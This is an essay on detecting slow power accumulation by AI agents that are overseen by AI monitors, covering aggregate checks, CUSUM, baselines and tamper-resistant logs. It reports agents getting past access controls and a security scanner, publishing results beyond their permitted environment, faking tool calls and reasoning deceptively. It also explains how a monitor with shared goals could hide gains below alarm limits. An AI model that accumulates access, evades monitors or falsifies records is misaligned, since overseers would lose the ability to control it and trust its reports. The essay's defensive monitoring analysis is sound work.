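# Detecting gradual power accumulation by AI when the monitors are AI systems too

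## Small steps, running totals and monitors that may not be neutral

An AI system accumulates power when its computing resources, its access to other systems or its influence over people grow beyond what people approved. The growth can happen all at once, for example through a break-in, or in steps so small that nobody reacts to any of them. The usual proposal for catching slow growth is to add up what the system has gained and compare the total with the approved level. This works only if whoever keeps the total is reliable. AI companies now run too many AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for people to read everything the agents do, so other AI systems do much of the reading. These monitors search the records, pick out what looks wrong and decide which findings reach a person. Some of them may have the same blind spots as the agents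 they watch or, in the worst case, the same aims. A total within the approved level would then be weak evidence that the agents have not accumulated power.

### Salami tactics

The term "salami tactics", which means reaching a large goal through steps each too small to provoke a response, comes from postwar Hungary. Most accounts credit it to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, though the historian Norman Stone thought that one of Rákosi's opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer, might have coined it. The centre-right Smallholders' Party was the strongest in the country after the war, and the Communists could not have removed it in one move. Rákosi instead accused particular opponents of being fascists or friends of fascists, and pressed the party to expel them. It lost its right wing first, then its centre, then the more independent-minded members of its left, until the remaining politicians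 were willing to work with the Communists. No single expulsion seemed worth a fight to the members who kept their seats, and the Smallholders carried out much of Rákosi's plan themselves when they should have resisted it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a defender lets this happen in *Arms and Influence*, his 1966 book on threats and deterrence. In his example, parents tell their child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, which hardly counts. Then he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. He wades a little, pauses, and wades a little further, and before long the parents have given up on the rule and are only asking him to stay close. The rule sets no clear boundary, so no step is an obvious place to enforce it. Enforcing it would also mean starting a quarrel, and each step is too small to justify one.

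Suppose each step causes the defender a loss of *s*, and responding causes a larger loss, *r*. A defender who compares the two at every step never responds. After *n* steps the total loss is *n* × *s*, which exceeds *r* once *n* is greater than *r*/*s*, but the defender still compares *s* with *r* at the next step. Past losses do not change this comparison, since responding now may not recover them. The losses still to come would justify a response, but a defender who looks at one step at a time has no estimate of them. An attacker who can guess *r* will keep *s* below it.

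An aggregate check replaces this comparison. The defender fixes a baseline at the approved level, keeps a running total of everything above it, and commits in advance to respond when the total crosses a limit. The size of the latest step no longer matters, and a high total is evidence that more steps will follow.

In 1998 prosecutors charged four men with installing chips in Los Angeles petrol pumps that slightly overstated how much fuel each customer had bought. Customers noticed because the pumps had billed them for more petrol than their tanks could hold. The pumps kept the record of each sale, but they did not control the tanks' capacity, which gave customers an independent check. Without such a check, small thefts can continue for years. A man who serviced fare boxes for the transit agency in Edmonton, Canada, stole 37 tonnes of coins over 13 years, worth nearly 2.4 million Canadian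 dollars.

AI developers have begun to apply the idea. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's safeguards on its long-running models used to judge only whether a single action was allowed. They now track the direction of a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be working around an instruction or a safety boundary. But a session is still a short window. An agent that gained a little power in each of a thousand sessions would look ordinary in every one, and so would a thousand copies that each gained a little once. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination among agents that is visible only at the group level.

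### What an AI system could accumulate, and whether it means to

The most obvious resource an AI system can accumulate is compute (processors and time on them), which it can use to run more copies of itself. Credentials such as passwords and access keys give it access to more systems, and they keep working after the task that required them has ended. With money, it can buy compute and pay people. The least visible resource is influence over the system's own oversight, which could include how monitors are set up, what the logs contain, how developers train the next model, or what staff read about all of this. Unlike the other resources, which add to the running total, influence over a monitor can make later gains disappear from it.

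AI agents have already taken access that nobody gave them. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by agents in training or evaluation. OpenAI's categories for these incidents include getting around access controls, using exposed credentials and reaching internal components of other people's systems. OpenAI added that a notification does not mean that an agent reached private information or compromised anything. The incidents do not show agents keeping access for later, which accumulation would require.

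Much of the literature on slow AI risk concerns a different process. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system plotting against them. Institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and cooperation. As AI takes over the work, institutions depend less on people and face less pressure to serve them, even though each handover makes sense to whoever decides on it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes that many lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could wear down a society's resilience until a shock it would once have absorbed causes a collapse. She contrasts this accumulative risk hypothesis with the more familiar picture, in which a single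 overwhelming event does the damage.

Designers of an aggregate check need to know which of these processes it can catch. If a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, accumulates power on purpose, many steps have a single source, and people can end the growth by finding and stopping that source. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no such source. People approved every step, so the baseline rises with the AI's share of the work, and the excess over the baseline stays at zero however large that share becomes. Bookkeeping cannot fix this, so somebody would have to ask whether the baseline should have risen at all.

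An agent can also gain power without anyone, including the agent, intending it. Arora describes agents that collect tools and permissions over time without anyone reconsidering whether the original task still needs them, so that an agent ends up with far more scope than anyone approved. An aggregate check would detect this by comparing the agent's total scope with the approved level. Its practical advantage is that the person running it can act on the result without first settling what the system wants.

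### Four jobs, and why AI does most of them

Any aggregate check involves four jobs: recording what the watched system does, analysing the records (which includes adding them up), escalating any finding to someone with the authority to act on it, and responding. That person responds by halting a run, withdrawing access or deciding that the matter is harmless.

OpenAI's records have become too large for people to analyze themselves. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company began searching its records month by month for similar episodes. The records total roughly 50 petabytes. By OpenAI's estimate, Infobae reported, one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. That implies reading around 240 words a minute, day and night, and ten thousand such readers would still need 6,600 years. OpenAI uses nearly 7,000 advanced processors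 for the search, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and plans to add more. The volume is unlikely to shrink. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, with total usage rising rapidly.

The results of this search go through three rounds of AI filtering before human investigators see any of them. Wrongly dropping a result is therefore much worse than wrongly forwarding one. An investigator who receives something harmless loses some time but learns that the filter is too loose. If an AI analyst drops something important, no investigator ever sees it, and routine work won't reveal the mistake.

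AI systems now handle escalation too. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the layers of monitoring OpenAI now uses on its frontier training runs, evaluations and internal coding agents. Probes check a model's internal activity for telling patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether the case needs a human. People respond once an alert reaches them. In September 2026, when a model in training reached the live internet without permission, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

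That was a single conspicuous event. Activity that looks like routine work takes much longer to surface. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways, in one case during a task about public spending on skin medicines. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August when it reviewed its records, and the agencies learned of it between 10 and 24 September. Arora commented that an agent that meets a refusal and then tries another way in should set off an alarm. A monitor that sees only the individual requests will tend to treat them as routine work.

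### Four ways an AI monitor can fail

A simple case helps distinguish the failures. Suppose an agent gains one unit of some resource beyond its baseline each day, and its developer has promised to intervene when these gains total 100 units. With a perfect monitor, the developer intervenes on day 100.

The least sinister failure is simple error. If the monitor overlooks 30 per cent of the gains at random, the recorded total reaches 100 around day 143. The alarm comes late, but a lower limit would compensate. Real monitoring systems can fail at several points. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, examined a basic design in which one AI system reviews each action of another before it takes effect. According to the Indian Express, METR found that an action can fall outside the criteria, never reach the monitor, slip past it, or get through because a human reviewer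 wrongly clears it. Arora adds that developers seldom tell the monitor clearly what to look for.

Errors that the monitor shares with the watched system do more harm because they are not random. A monitor built on the same model as the agent, or trained on similar data, may have the same mistaken idea of what is allowed. In the Australian case, if training has taught an agent that trying another route after a refusal is ordinary diligence, a monitor with the same training may well class it the same way. Gains of that type never enter the total. The recorded total reaches the limit on day 500 if they make up 80 of every 100 units, and never reaches it if they make up all of them, however carefully the same monitor checks.

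Unlike the other two failures, leniency towards similar systems is an error of judgement rather than perception. The monitor detects the gain but records it as minor or probably authorised because the work resembles its own. If it records each unit as half a unit, the intervention comes on day 200. Leniency differs from a shared error because the same monitor would have reported the act in full if a person or an unfamiliar system had committed it. An investigator could in principle test for this by changing only the apparent author.

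The remaining possibility is that the monitor shares the accumulating AI's goals and omits steps from its record to help the accumulation succeed. How much it omits then depends on the developer's limit. If the developer intervenes at 100, the monitor keeps the recorded total comfortably below 100, and if the developer lowers the limit to 50, the monitor records a lower total. Such a monitor would also have a strong reason to report accurately whenever it suspected a test. Researchers call an AI monitor an untrusted monitor when nobody has been able to establish its honesty, mainly because they worry that it might share the other AI's goals in this way.

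Of the four failures, only shared goals amount to betrayal, but all four can look alike to the developer for a long time, since each produces a total below the limit and no alarm. The problem therefore matters even to a reader who finds conspiracy among AI systems far-fetched, because a shared error alone can keep the recorded total at zero. The right repair depends on the cause. More practice and clearer instructions reduce plain error, but they might only make a disloyal monitor better at betraying the developer.

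### What METR found in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the broadest public evidence on whether AI agents could go rogue inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot exercise under terms that let any of them withdraw silently. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a good deal of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to begin a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

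On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

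The findings on opportunity were mixed. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

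Accumulating power slowly over many months requires strategic judgement and stealth. The agents were weak in both, and METR had seen no real bid for lasting power. Both points count against the threat as of early 2026. The *Progress Report* also concludes that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, but both conclusions assume that the company is already looking. Salami tactics work by never giving it a reason to look, so METR's bound protects against gradual growth only if something raises the alarm first. If OpenAI's search of its own records is any guide, the investigation itself would rely on AI analysts for most of the reading.

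The finding also dates from March, and the limits on stealth and strategy that METR observed then may no longer hold. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but there was no sign of a published repeat by late November. METR's work that autumn was narrower or had another subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly lightweight review of one company's account of its own risks, and relied solely on the company's internal report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) dealt with how much AI speeds up research at that company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four outside organisations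 that had begun to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. Four days later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models and reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

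## Choosing what to add up and detecting slow growth

No single number measures how much power an AI system has. An aggregate check must track things that people can count and that an AI accumulating power would need. Ordinary work uses all of these things too, so a rise in any total can have an innocent explanation.

### Quantities worth totalling

Compute is the natural place to start, because an AI system needs it for almost everything else. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose counting the compute that agents can assign to experiments without human approval. Their report for the safety organisation Apollo Research examines how far AI companies have delegated research to AI agents. An agent that gains more of this compute can run larger experiments and start more sub-agents without asking anyone. Total compute is a worse measure, since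 it rises whenever a company gives its agents more to do. By November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, and it had put around 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem for 88 hours. All of that work could be legitimate, so it is more useful to add up the compute hours that nobody can trace to an approved project.

Credentials that still work are a stock, so the check should count how many exist on a given day. The count should rise when new projects need credentials and fall as projects end. If it keeps climbing while the workload stays level, either an agent is collecting credentials or nobody is cancelling the old ones. The number of credentials whose task has ended is therefore more informative than the total. A plain count can also mislead because one administrator credential may give more access than a thousand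 read-only ones.

Standing permissions, such as leave to run a certain type of command without asking, stay in force until somebody withdraws them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety-engineering methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. It describes how exceptions to the permission rules could pile up over weeks and months, each a reasonable response to some delay. The researchers had no operational data, so they could not confirm that this happens at any real company. They want auditors to see both the number of exceptions and their age. A rise in the number is weak evidence of anything, because agents that take on new kinds of work need new permissions. Age is more useful, because an exception that is a year old and that no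 current task uses is hard to justify.

Some processes keep running after their task has ended. Most of these will be accidents, such as parts of a crashed job that never shut down, so their number should stay near a level that depends on how busy the agents are and how often somebody cleans up. A rise that remains after a clean-up is worth investigating. METR studied rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. These could first appear in the records as processes that don't belong to any current task.

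Changes to a company's code can alter its permissions, logs and monitors, so the check should also count the changes that agents merge without human review. This count is almost certain to grow for innocent reasons. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026, and the number of human reviewers does not grow with the volume of code. A company could make the count more useful by counting changes to access controls and monitoring separately. The count will probably still be too low, because some changes that a person has formally reviewed have had no real human scrutiny. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent submits its own explanation with its code, and that even a careful reviewer tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

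Exceptions to monitoring rules should have the lowest limit, because each one weakens the monitoring itself. A rule against a rare and serious event should hardly ever fire, but staff may delete it because it has never caught anything. Some exceptions are innocent, typically those made because a new tool keeps setting off a badly written rule, and they should expire once someone has rewritten the rule. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening the oversight of agents, along with approving a costly training run, among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse.

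These totals have no common unit, so each needs its own limit. A system could then go unnoticed by staying just under all six limits. A company could add an alarm for several totals rising at once, though such a rise would not prove coordination. Carlucci and colleagues expect controls to loosen together even without coordination, because pressure to be productive, tiredness with alerts and growing trust in the agents affect all of them. Someone should still investigate, since the safety margin shrinks whatever the cause.

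### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose a company sets an alert for any month in which a total grows by more than 5 per cent. Growth of 3 per cent a month never triggers it, even though the total doubles in about two years (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03). If the company instead sets the alert for a total more than 20 per cent above a fixed baseline, the same growth triggers it in month seven, when the total goes from 19.4 to 23 per cent above the baseline.

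The monthly alert fails because it compares each month's total only with the previous month's, so all earlier growth becomes part of the baseline. Smoothing does not help much. If the company compares each month with the average of the previous three, steady growth of 3 per cent a month appears as an excess of about 6 per cent every month, however large the total becomes. Looking back further catches slower growth, but still not all of it. A check that looks back *m* months and allows a rise of *L* misses any steady monthly growth below (1 + *L*)^(1/*m*) − 1. With a 20 per cent limit and a comparison with the same month a year earlier, that threshold is about 1.5 per cent a month, enough to double the total in just under four years.

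A baseline can also move without anyone choosing to move it, because an automated monitor that learns what is normal from recent activity will come to treat slow growth as normal. Carlucci and colleagues describe a version of this in code. Agents write code, tests and documentation that become part of the codebase, and both the agents and the reviewers then judge later work against it. If the agents have a consistent bias, it ends up in the tests that ought to catch it. It is therefore safer to take the baseline from what people approved than from what the agents have been doing.

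### Who may raise the baseline, and the cost of false alarms

A fixed baseline has to change eventually, because legitimate growth can be very fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. That is average growth of at least 70 per cent a month. Any total that grew in proportion would have passed a 20 per cent limit within weeks, and the alarm would have reflected only the company's use of its own product.

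False alarms use up reviewers' limited time. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that its monitors flag. False alarms also tempt people to loosen the check. If staff respond to every alarm by moving the baseline up to the current total, the fixed baseline becomes a moving one, and growth of 3 per cent a month continues with an alarm every seven months. After four such alarms the total has more than doubled, though each person who moved the baseline could point to an increase of only 23 per cent. A company can make the cumulative growth visible by keeping the original baseline and showing the total against it whenever someone proposes a reset.

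A check can also avoid many false alarms by subtracting approved growth in advance. Each new project would come with a compute budget and a list of the access it needs, and the check would count only what exceeded them. The check would then depend on accurate approvals, since a project that asks for twice the compute it needs gives its agents room to grow undetected. Somebody should periodically compare budgets with use and take back whatever is unused.

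Neither the AI system under review nor the AI that keeps the total should be able to reset the system's baseline. A named person outside the project seeking the reset should make that decision. Carlucci and colleagues found no such person in AI companies' published safety frameworks. The frameworks describe access controls but don't name anyone who writes and updates the policies behind them. They also give a named role the authority to expand a deployment before an audit is complete, but give no role the authority to shrink one. Companies may have filled these roles without disclosing it. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

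Naming a person to decide on a reset may not be enough if an AI system prepares the case for it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The person who decides should look at the original baseline and the history of resets before reading the agent's recommendation.

US banking shows the effect of a limit that hardly ever changes. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The limit dates from 1970, and inflation has since reduced its real value, so more and more ordinary transactions exceed it. In a letter to FinCEN's director, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the reporting thresholds outdated and criticized the emphasis on low-value reports. By July, lawmakers from both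 parties were pressing her to raise the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). She said that officials might raise it, although their current rule proposal did not include an increase.

A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years. Banks and their customers could argue for a higher threshold but could not set one. An AI company could also adjust its baseline on a schedule, provided it ties the baseline to something the agents do not control. The number of projects people have approved might work, but the agents' workload would not, because agents can create work for themselves.

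### Whose steps count together

A total also depends on whose steps it includes. Without a rule for combining transactions, a bank customer could avoid a report by depositing $6,000 twice. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a US bank to combine cash transactions across all its domestic branches and treat them as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. In FinCEN's example, a man deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and later that day deposits $6,000 in cash into his employer's. If the bank knows that he made both deposits, it must count them as $11,000.

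The one-day window leaves a gap, since someone who deposits $9,000 every day never reaches the limit. A separate section of the regulations (GPO, 2013) closes this gap by banning structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade the reporting requirement. The ban covers any amounts, over any number of days and at any number of institutions, as long as the purpose is evasion.

A person's purpose is hard to prove, and an AI system's may be harder. An AI company holds its own records, so it can avoid the question in most cases by adding them up over a window much longer than a day, even over years. A written ban on splitting requests to stay under a limit would still be useful because it would give monitors a definite pattern to look for, such as a long run of requests that each stop just short of needing approval.

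In a company takeover, several shareholders can together take control while none of them holds a large stake. Britain's Takeover Code normally requires anyone who reaches 30 per cent of the votes to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The Code adds together the holdings of people "acting in concert", meaning people who cooperate to gain or consolidate control under a formal or informal agreement or understanding. It also treats certain parties, such as a company and its subsidiaries, as acting in concert unless they can show otherwise.

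Copies of one AI model fit the main definition badly. Shareholders need an understanding to coordinate because they start with separate interests, but copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so each may take the same small extra step in the same situation without communicating. An investigator looking for an agreement would find none, though the effect on the total would be the same as if one existed.

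Pistillo and colleagues would use a broader test, measuring the resources available to agents individually or "in groups able to coordinate", which includes agents that have not yet coordinated. Applying this test requires knowing which agents can communicate with each other, and a list of approved channels is not enough to establish that. According to Arora's account in The Indian Express, the roughly 700 agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack used a means of communication that agents had devised themselves.

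The takeover rules' presumption is a better precedent. Under a similar presumption, a company would count all copies of a model together by default and separate them only for a stated reason. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A total across all of them would rise and fall with the company's business, and one agent that collected 50 credentials would barely change it. The company therefore also needs smaller totals for each agent and each task. The phrase "on behalf of" in the banking rule suggests another total, covering everything a particular agent or account could end up using, whoever obtained it. Totals should also carry over when a new version replaces an old one, because the credentials and permissions usually remain.

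Whatever grouping rule a company uses, it cannot add up steps it cannot see. Arora notes that when agents from different companies deal with each other, half of the activity happens on another company's systems. A bank has the same difficulty with a customer who also uses other banks, but the ban on structuring applies across institutions, and the government receives reports from all of them. No equivalent body collects totals from AI companies.

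### Judging whole sequences

Some steps are hard to count because they matter only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model, given to a small group of internal users, that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour looking for a way to publish results outside its permitted environment and found one. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security scanner blocked it, it got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The model was open about its purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

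OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added its monitor for whole sessions. This monitor is meant to judge, in OpenAI's words, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

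OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company gave no detection rate. It acknowledged that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, which makes a small test harder to interpret.

Low-severity misses matter most for slow accumulation. In one such miss, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user, and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees, with no good reason to do either. A reviewer could fairly call that minor, but salami tactics consist entirely of minor steps. An aggregate check can add up such findings over months if monitors pass them on even when they do not justify a pause.

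### A boundary in writing

A monitor that judges where a sequence is heading still needs a definition of where the agent's authority ends. Arora calls this limit the delegated-autonomy boundary, and he told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." He expects organisations to deploy more agents without specifying what the agents may do. Their many monitoring dashboards would then compare the agents with a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour.

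A usable boundary for an aggregate check might be that the agents on a project, including every copy and sub-agent they start, may together hold no more than 40 live credentials at any time, and only the head of security may raise that number. This specifies the quantity, the group, the limit and the person who can change it. Two monitors that check the same records against it should get the same answer, and so should a human auditor. An instruction to "avoid excessive access" would leave each monitor to decide what counts as excessive, and monitors with similar training would probably make similar decisions.

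A written rule can still conflict with other instructions. In the publication incident, OpenAI's model had orders to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit them to a public site, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions. The boundary should therefore state that it overrides any instruction an agent comes across while working.

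### The cumulative sum test

Some totals vary from day to day for unimportant reasons, and this variation can hide slow growth. Suppose a group of agents has approval to use 100 hours of discretionary compute a day, and its use averages 100 hours with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely readings scatter around their average) of 10. The standard industrial alert goes off when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 130 or below 70. If average use rises to 105 hours, an increase of half a standard deviation, the chance of an alert on any given day is only about 0.6 per cent, so the alert takes 155 days on average to go off.

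The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, uses all the readings together. It first converts each reading *x* into a number of standard deviations above the baseline:

*y* = (*x* − baseline) / standard deviation

It then keeps a running sum:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

Each reading adds its excess to the sum, minus a small allowance *k* for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so an agent can't use low readings from quiet weeks to offset later increases. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Engineers usually set *k* to half the rise they want to catch quickly. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

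A textbook chapter on quality control, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. None of the next eight readings crosses the three-sigma limit. But the cumulative sum rises from 0.14 after the seventh reading to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, triggering the alarm on the fifth reading after the change.

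The chapter also compares how many readings each method needs on average. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives matching figures and adds the row for a quarter of a standard deviation. Both use a version of CUSUM that detects falls as well as rises.

| Sustained rise, in standard deviations | Three-sigma alert | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
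| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM needs 38 readings to detect a rise of half a standard deviation, compared with 155 for the three-sigma alert, and CUSUM produces fewer false alarms. The three-sigma alert is slightly faster for very large jumps, so engineers often run both. After an alarm and a correction, engineers can restart the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero in case the correction did not work. This cuts the 38 readings to 29 but produces a false alarm every 430 readings instead of every 465. An AI company could also restart the sum at *h*/2 after raising a baseline or installing a new model.

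Grouping can make the test much more sensitive. Suppose that 100 copies of a model each raise their use by a twentieth of a standard deviation, which no test of a single copy would detect in a reasonable time. If their daily variations are independent, the rise in the group's total is 100 times as large as in one copy's, but the standard deviation of the total is only 10 times as large. The total therefore rises by half its standard deviation, and CUSUM should catch it in about 38 days. Grouping helps less if the copies get busy on the same days, as they would when they share a workload.

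The published figures assume independent readings with a known average and constant variance. Agents' compute use follows weekly cycles and jumps when projects start suddenly, so a real check would do worse unless it first adjusted for these patterns. The baseline must also come from a period before any accumulation began, or from the approvals. Otherwise the test will treat growth that has already happened as normal.

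### When the analyst understates each reading

Suppose an AI analyst prepares the daily figure. Real use rises from 100 hours to 105, and from that day the analyst reports each reading 5 hours too low. The reported figures still average 100 and vary as they did before, so they are statistically identical to those of a group that has not grown. CUSUM will raise an alarm about once every 465 days, as it would if use had not risen, and a smaller *k* or *h* would only add false alarms.

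The missing 5 hours are only half a standard deviation, so a person who looked at a few of the false figures would see nothing odd. If the analyst hides only half of the rise, a quarter of a standard deviation remains, and the average time to an alarm still goes from 38 days to 139. An analyst that honestly misclassified 5 hours a day as approved work would produce the same figures as one that deliberately hid the whole rise.

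If the analyst was already reporting 5 hours too few when someone measured the baseline from its reports, the baseline would also be 5 hours too low, and a later rise would still show. To hide growth, the analyst would have to leave out more hours as the real total rose. If the real total grew by 3 per cent a month, the analyst would have to leave out about half of it after two years.

The missing hours also add up. In the example, they reach 500 after 100 days, so an independent record of the same compute, such as a supplier's bill, would differ from the analyst's total by 500 hours.

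## Keeping records the watched system cannot change

A supplier's bill would expose the missing 500 hours because the AI analyst cannot alter it. An AI that is accumulating power and can access the other records can control the total by writing false entries, editing true ones, or leaving entries out. The total then stays below the limit however much power the AI has gained, so people cannot use it to tell whether the AI has gained any.

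Agents have already falsified records. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained successfully faked tool calls (an agent's requests to use other software). Arora told The Indian Express that having a monitor read records the watched system can edit is "a real weak point, not a hypothetical one".

### Five kinds of record, by distance from the agent

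| Record | What the agent could change | What people can learn from it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | All of it | Its stated purpose and results | Whatever it leaves out |
| Transcript of its reasoning and tool calls | Much of the content | Its apparent purpose and the order of its steps | What the programs it started went on to do |
| Platform logs, such as those of the job scheduler | Whatever its permissions reach | Which account used which machine or credential, and when | Purpose, and who was behind a shared account |
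| Network logs from separate equipment | Very little | Which machines connected where, when, and how much data they sent | Work inside one machine, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Bills and power meters that someone else runs | Nothing, unless it can reach that party's systems | Total use | Who used it and why, and anything that needs little compute |

An agent's own account is still worth reading, because agents sometimes admit to misconduct. OpenAI's long-running model openly described its workarounds to the user. But when an agent reports no misconduct, there may have been none, or the agent may be hiding it.

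Transcripts are the best evidence of purpose. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack left signs of deception in their written reasoning. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers such reasoning the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. This evidence may become scarcer, since GPT-6 Astra uses a technique that bypasses written reasoning. Transcripts can also be incomplete even when the agent is honest. Pydantic, which sells monitoring software, points out that a developer can trace an agent's tool calls and still not know what happened on the machine. For example, a script that the agent ran may have opened a credentials file, or borrowed code may have made an outside connection.

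How much a platform log can be trusted depends on where it comes from. Ordinary application logs are stored on the machine where the agent runs, and hoop.dev, another vendor, warns that an attacker who controls the agent can suppress or alter them. Some agents now write standardised logs themselves. Origin, a security company, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have built this into their agents partly because network traffic is hard to intercept, since some programs block decryption by intermediaries and formats vary and change quickly. A log that the agent writes deserves no more trust than a transcript, though it may look like a platform record. Anyone who relies on a log should find out which program writes each entry and who has permission to change that program.

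Bills and power meters are the hardest records to falsify and the least detailed. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 machines runs almost continuously for a month, and each machine draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle. The cluster uses about 7.2 million kilowatt-hours. If agents secretly put idle machines to work for 600 machine-hours, they add 4,200 kilowatt-hours, or 0.06 per cent, too little to notice on the bill. If staff can predict the bill to within 1 per cent, they would notice only when the hidden work passed roughly 10,000 machine-hours. The meter is independent only if copies of the same AI do not run the supplier's billing.

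It therefore makes sense to take each total from whichever sufficiently precise record is furthest from the watched system, and to use the transcripts to explain it. If the total and the transcripts don't match, someone should investigate why.

### Preventing later edits

A company can make log entries very hard to alter once a system has written them. The usual method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. An agent with enough access could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider. Anyone can then check the chain against that copy.

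This protects only what the log already contains. An entry that was false when it was written still gets a valid fingerprint. Deleting an entry breaks the chain and can be detected, but the chain cannot show that an action was never logged. Even a complete record may never reach a monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's Codex coding agents that should have been monitored between May and July 2026 may have gone unreviewed.

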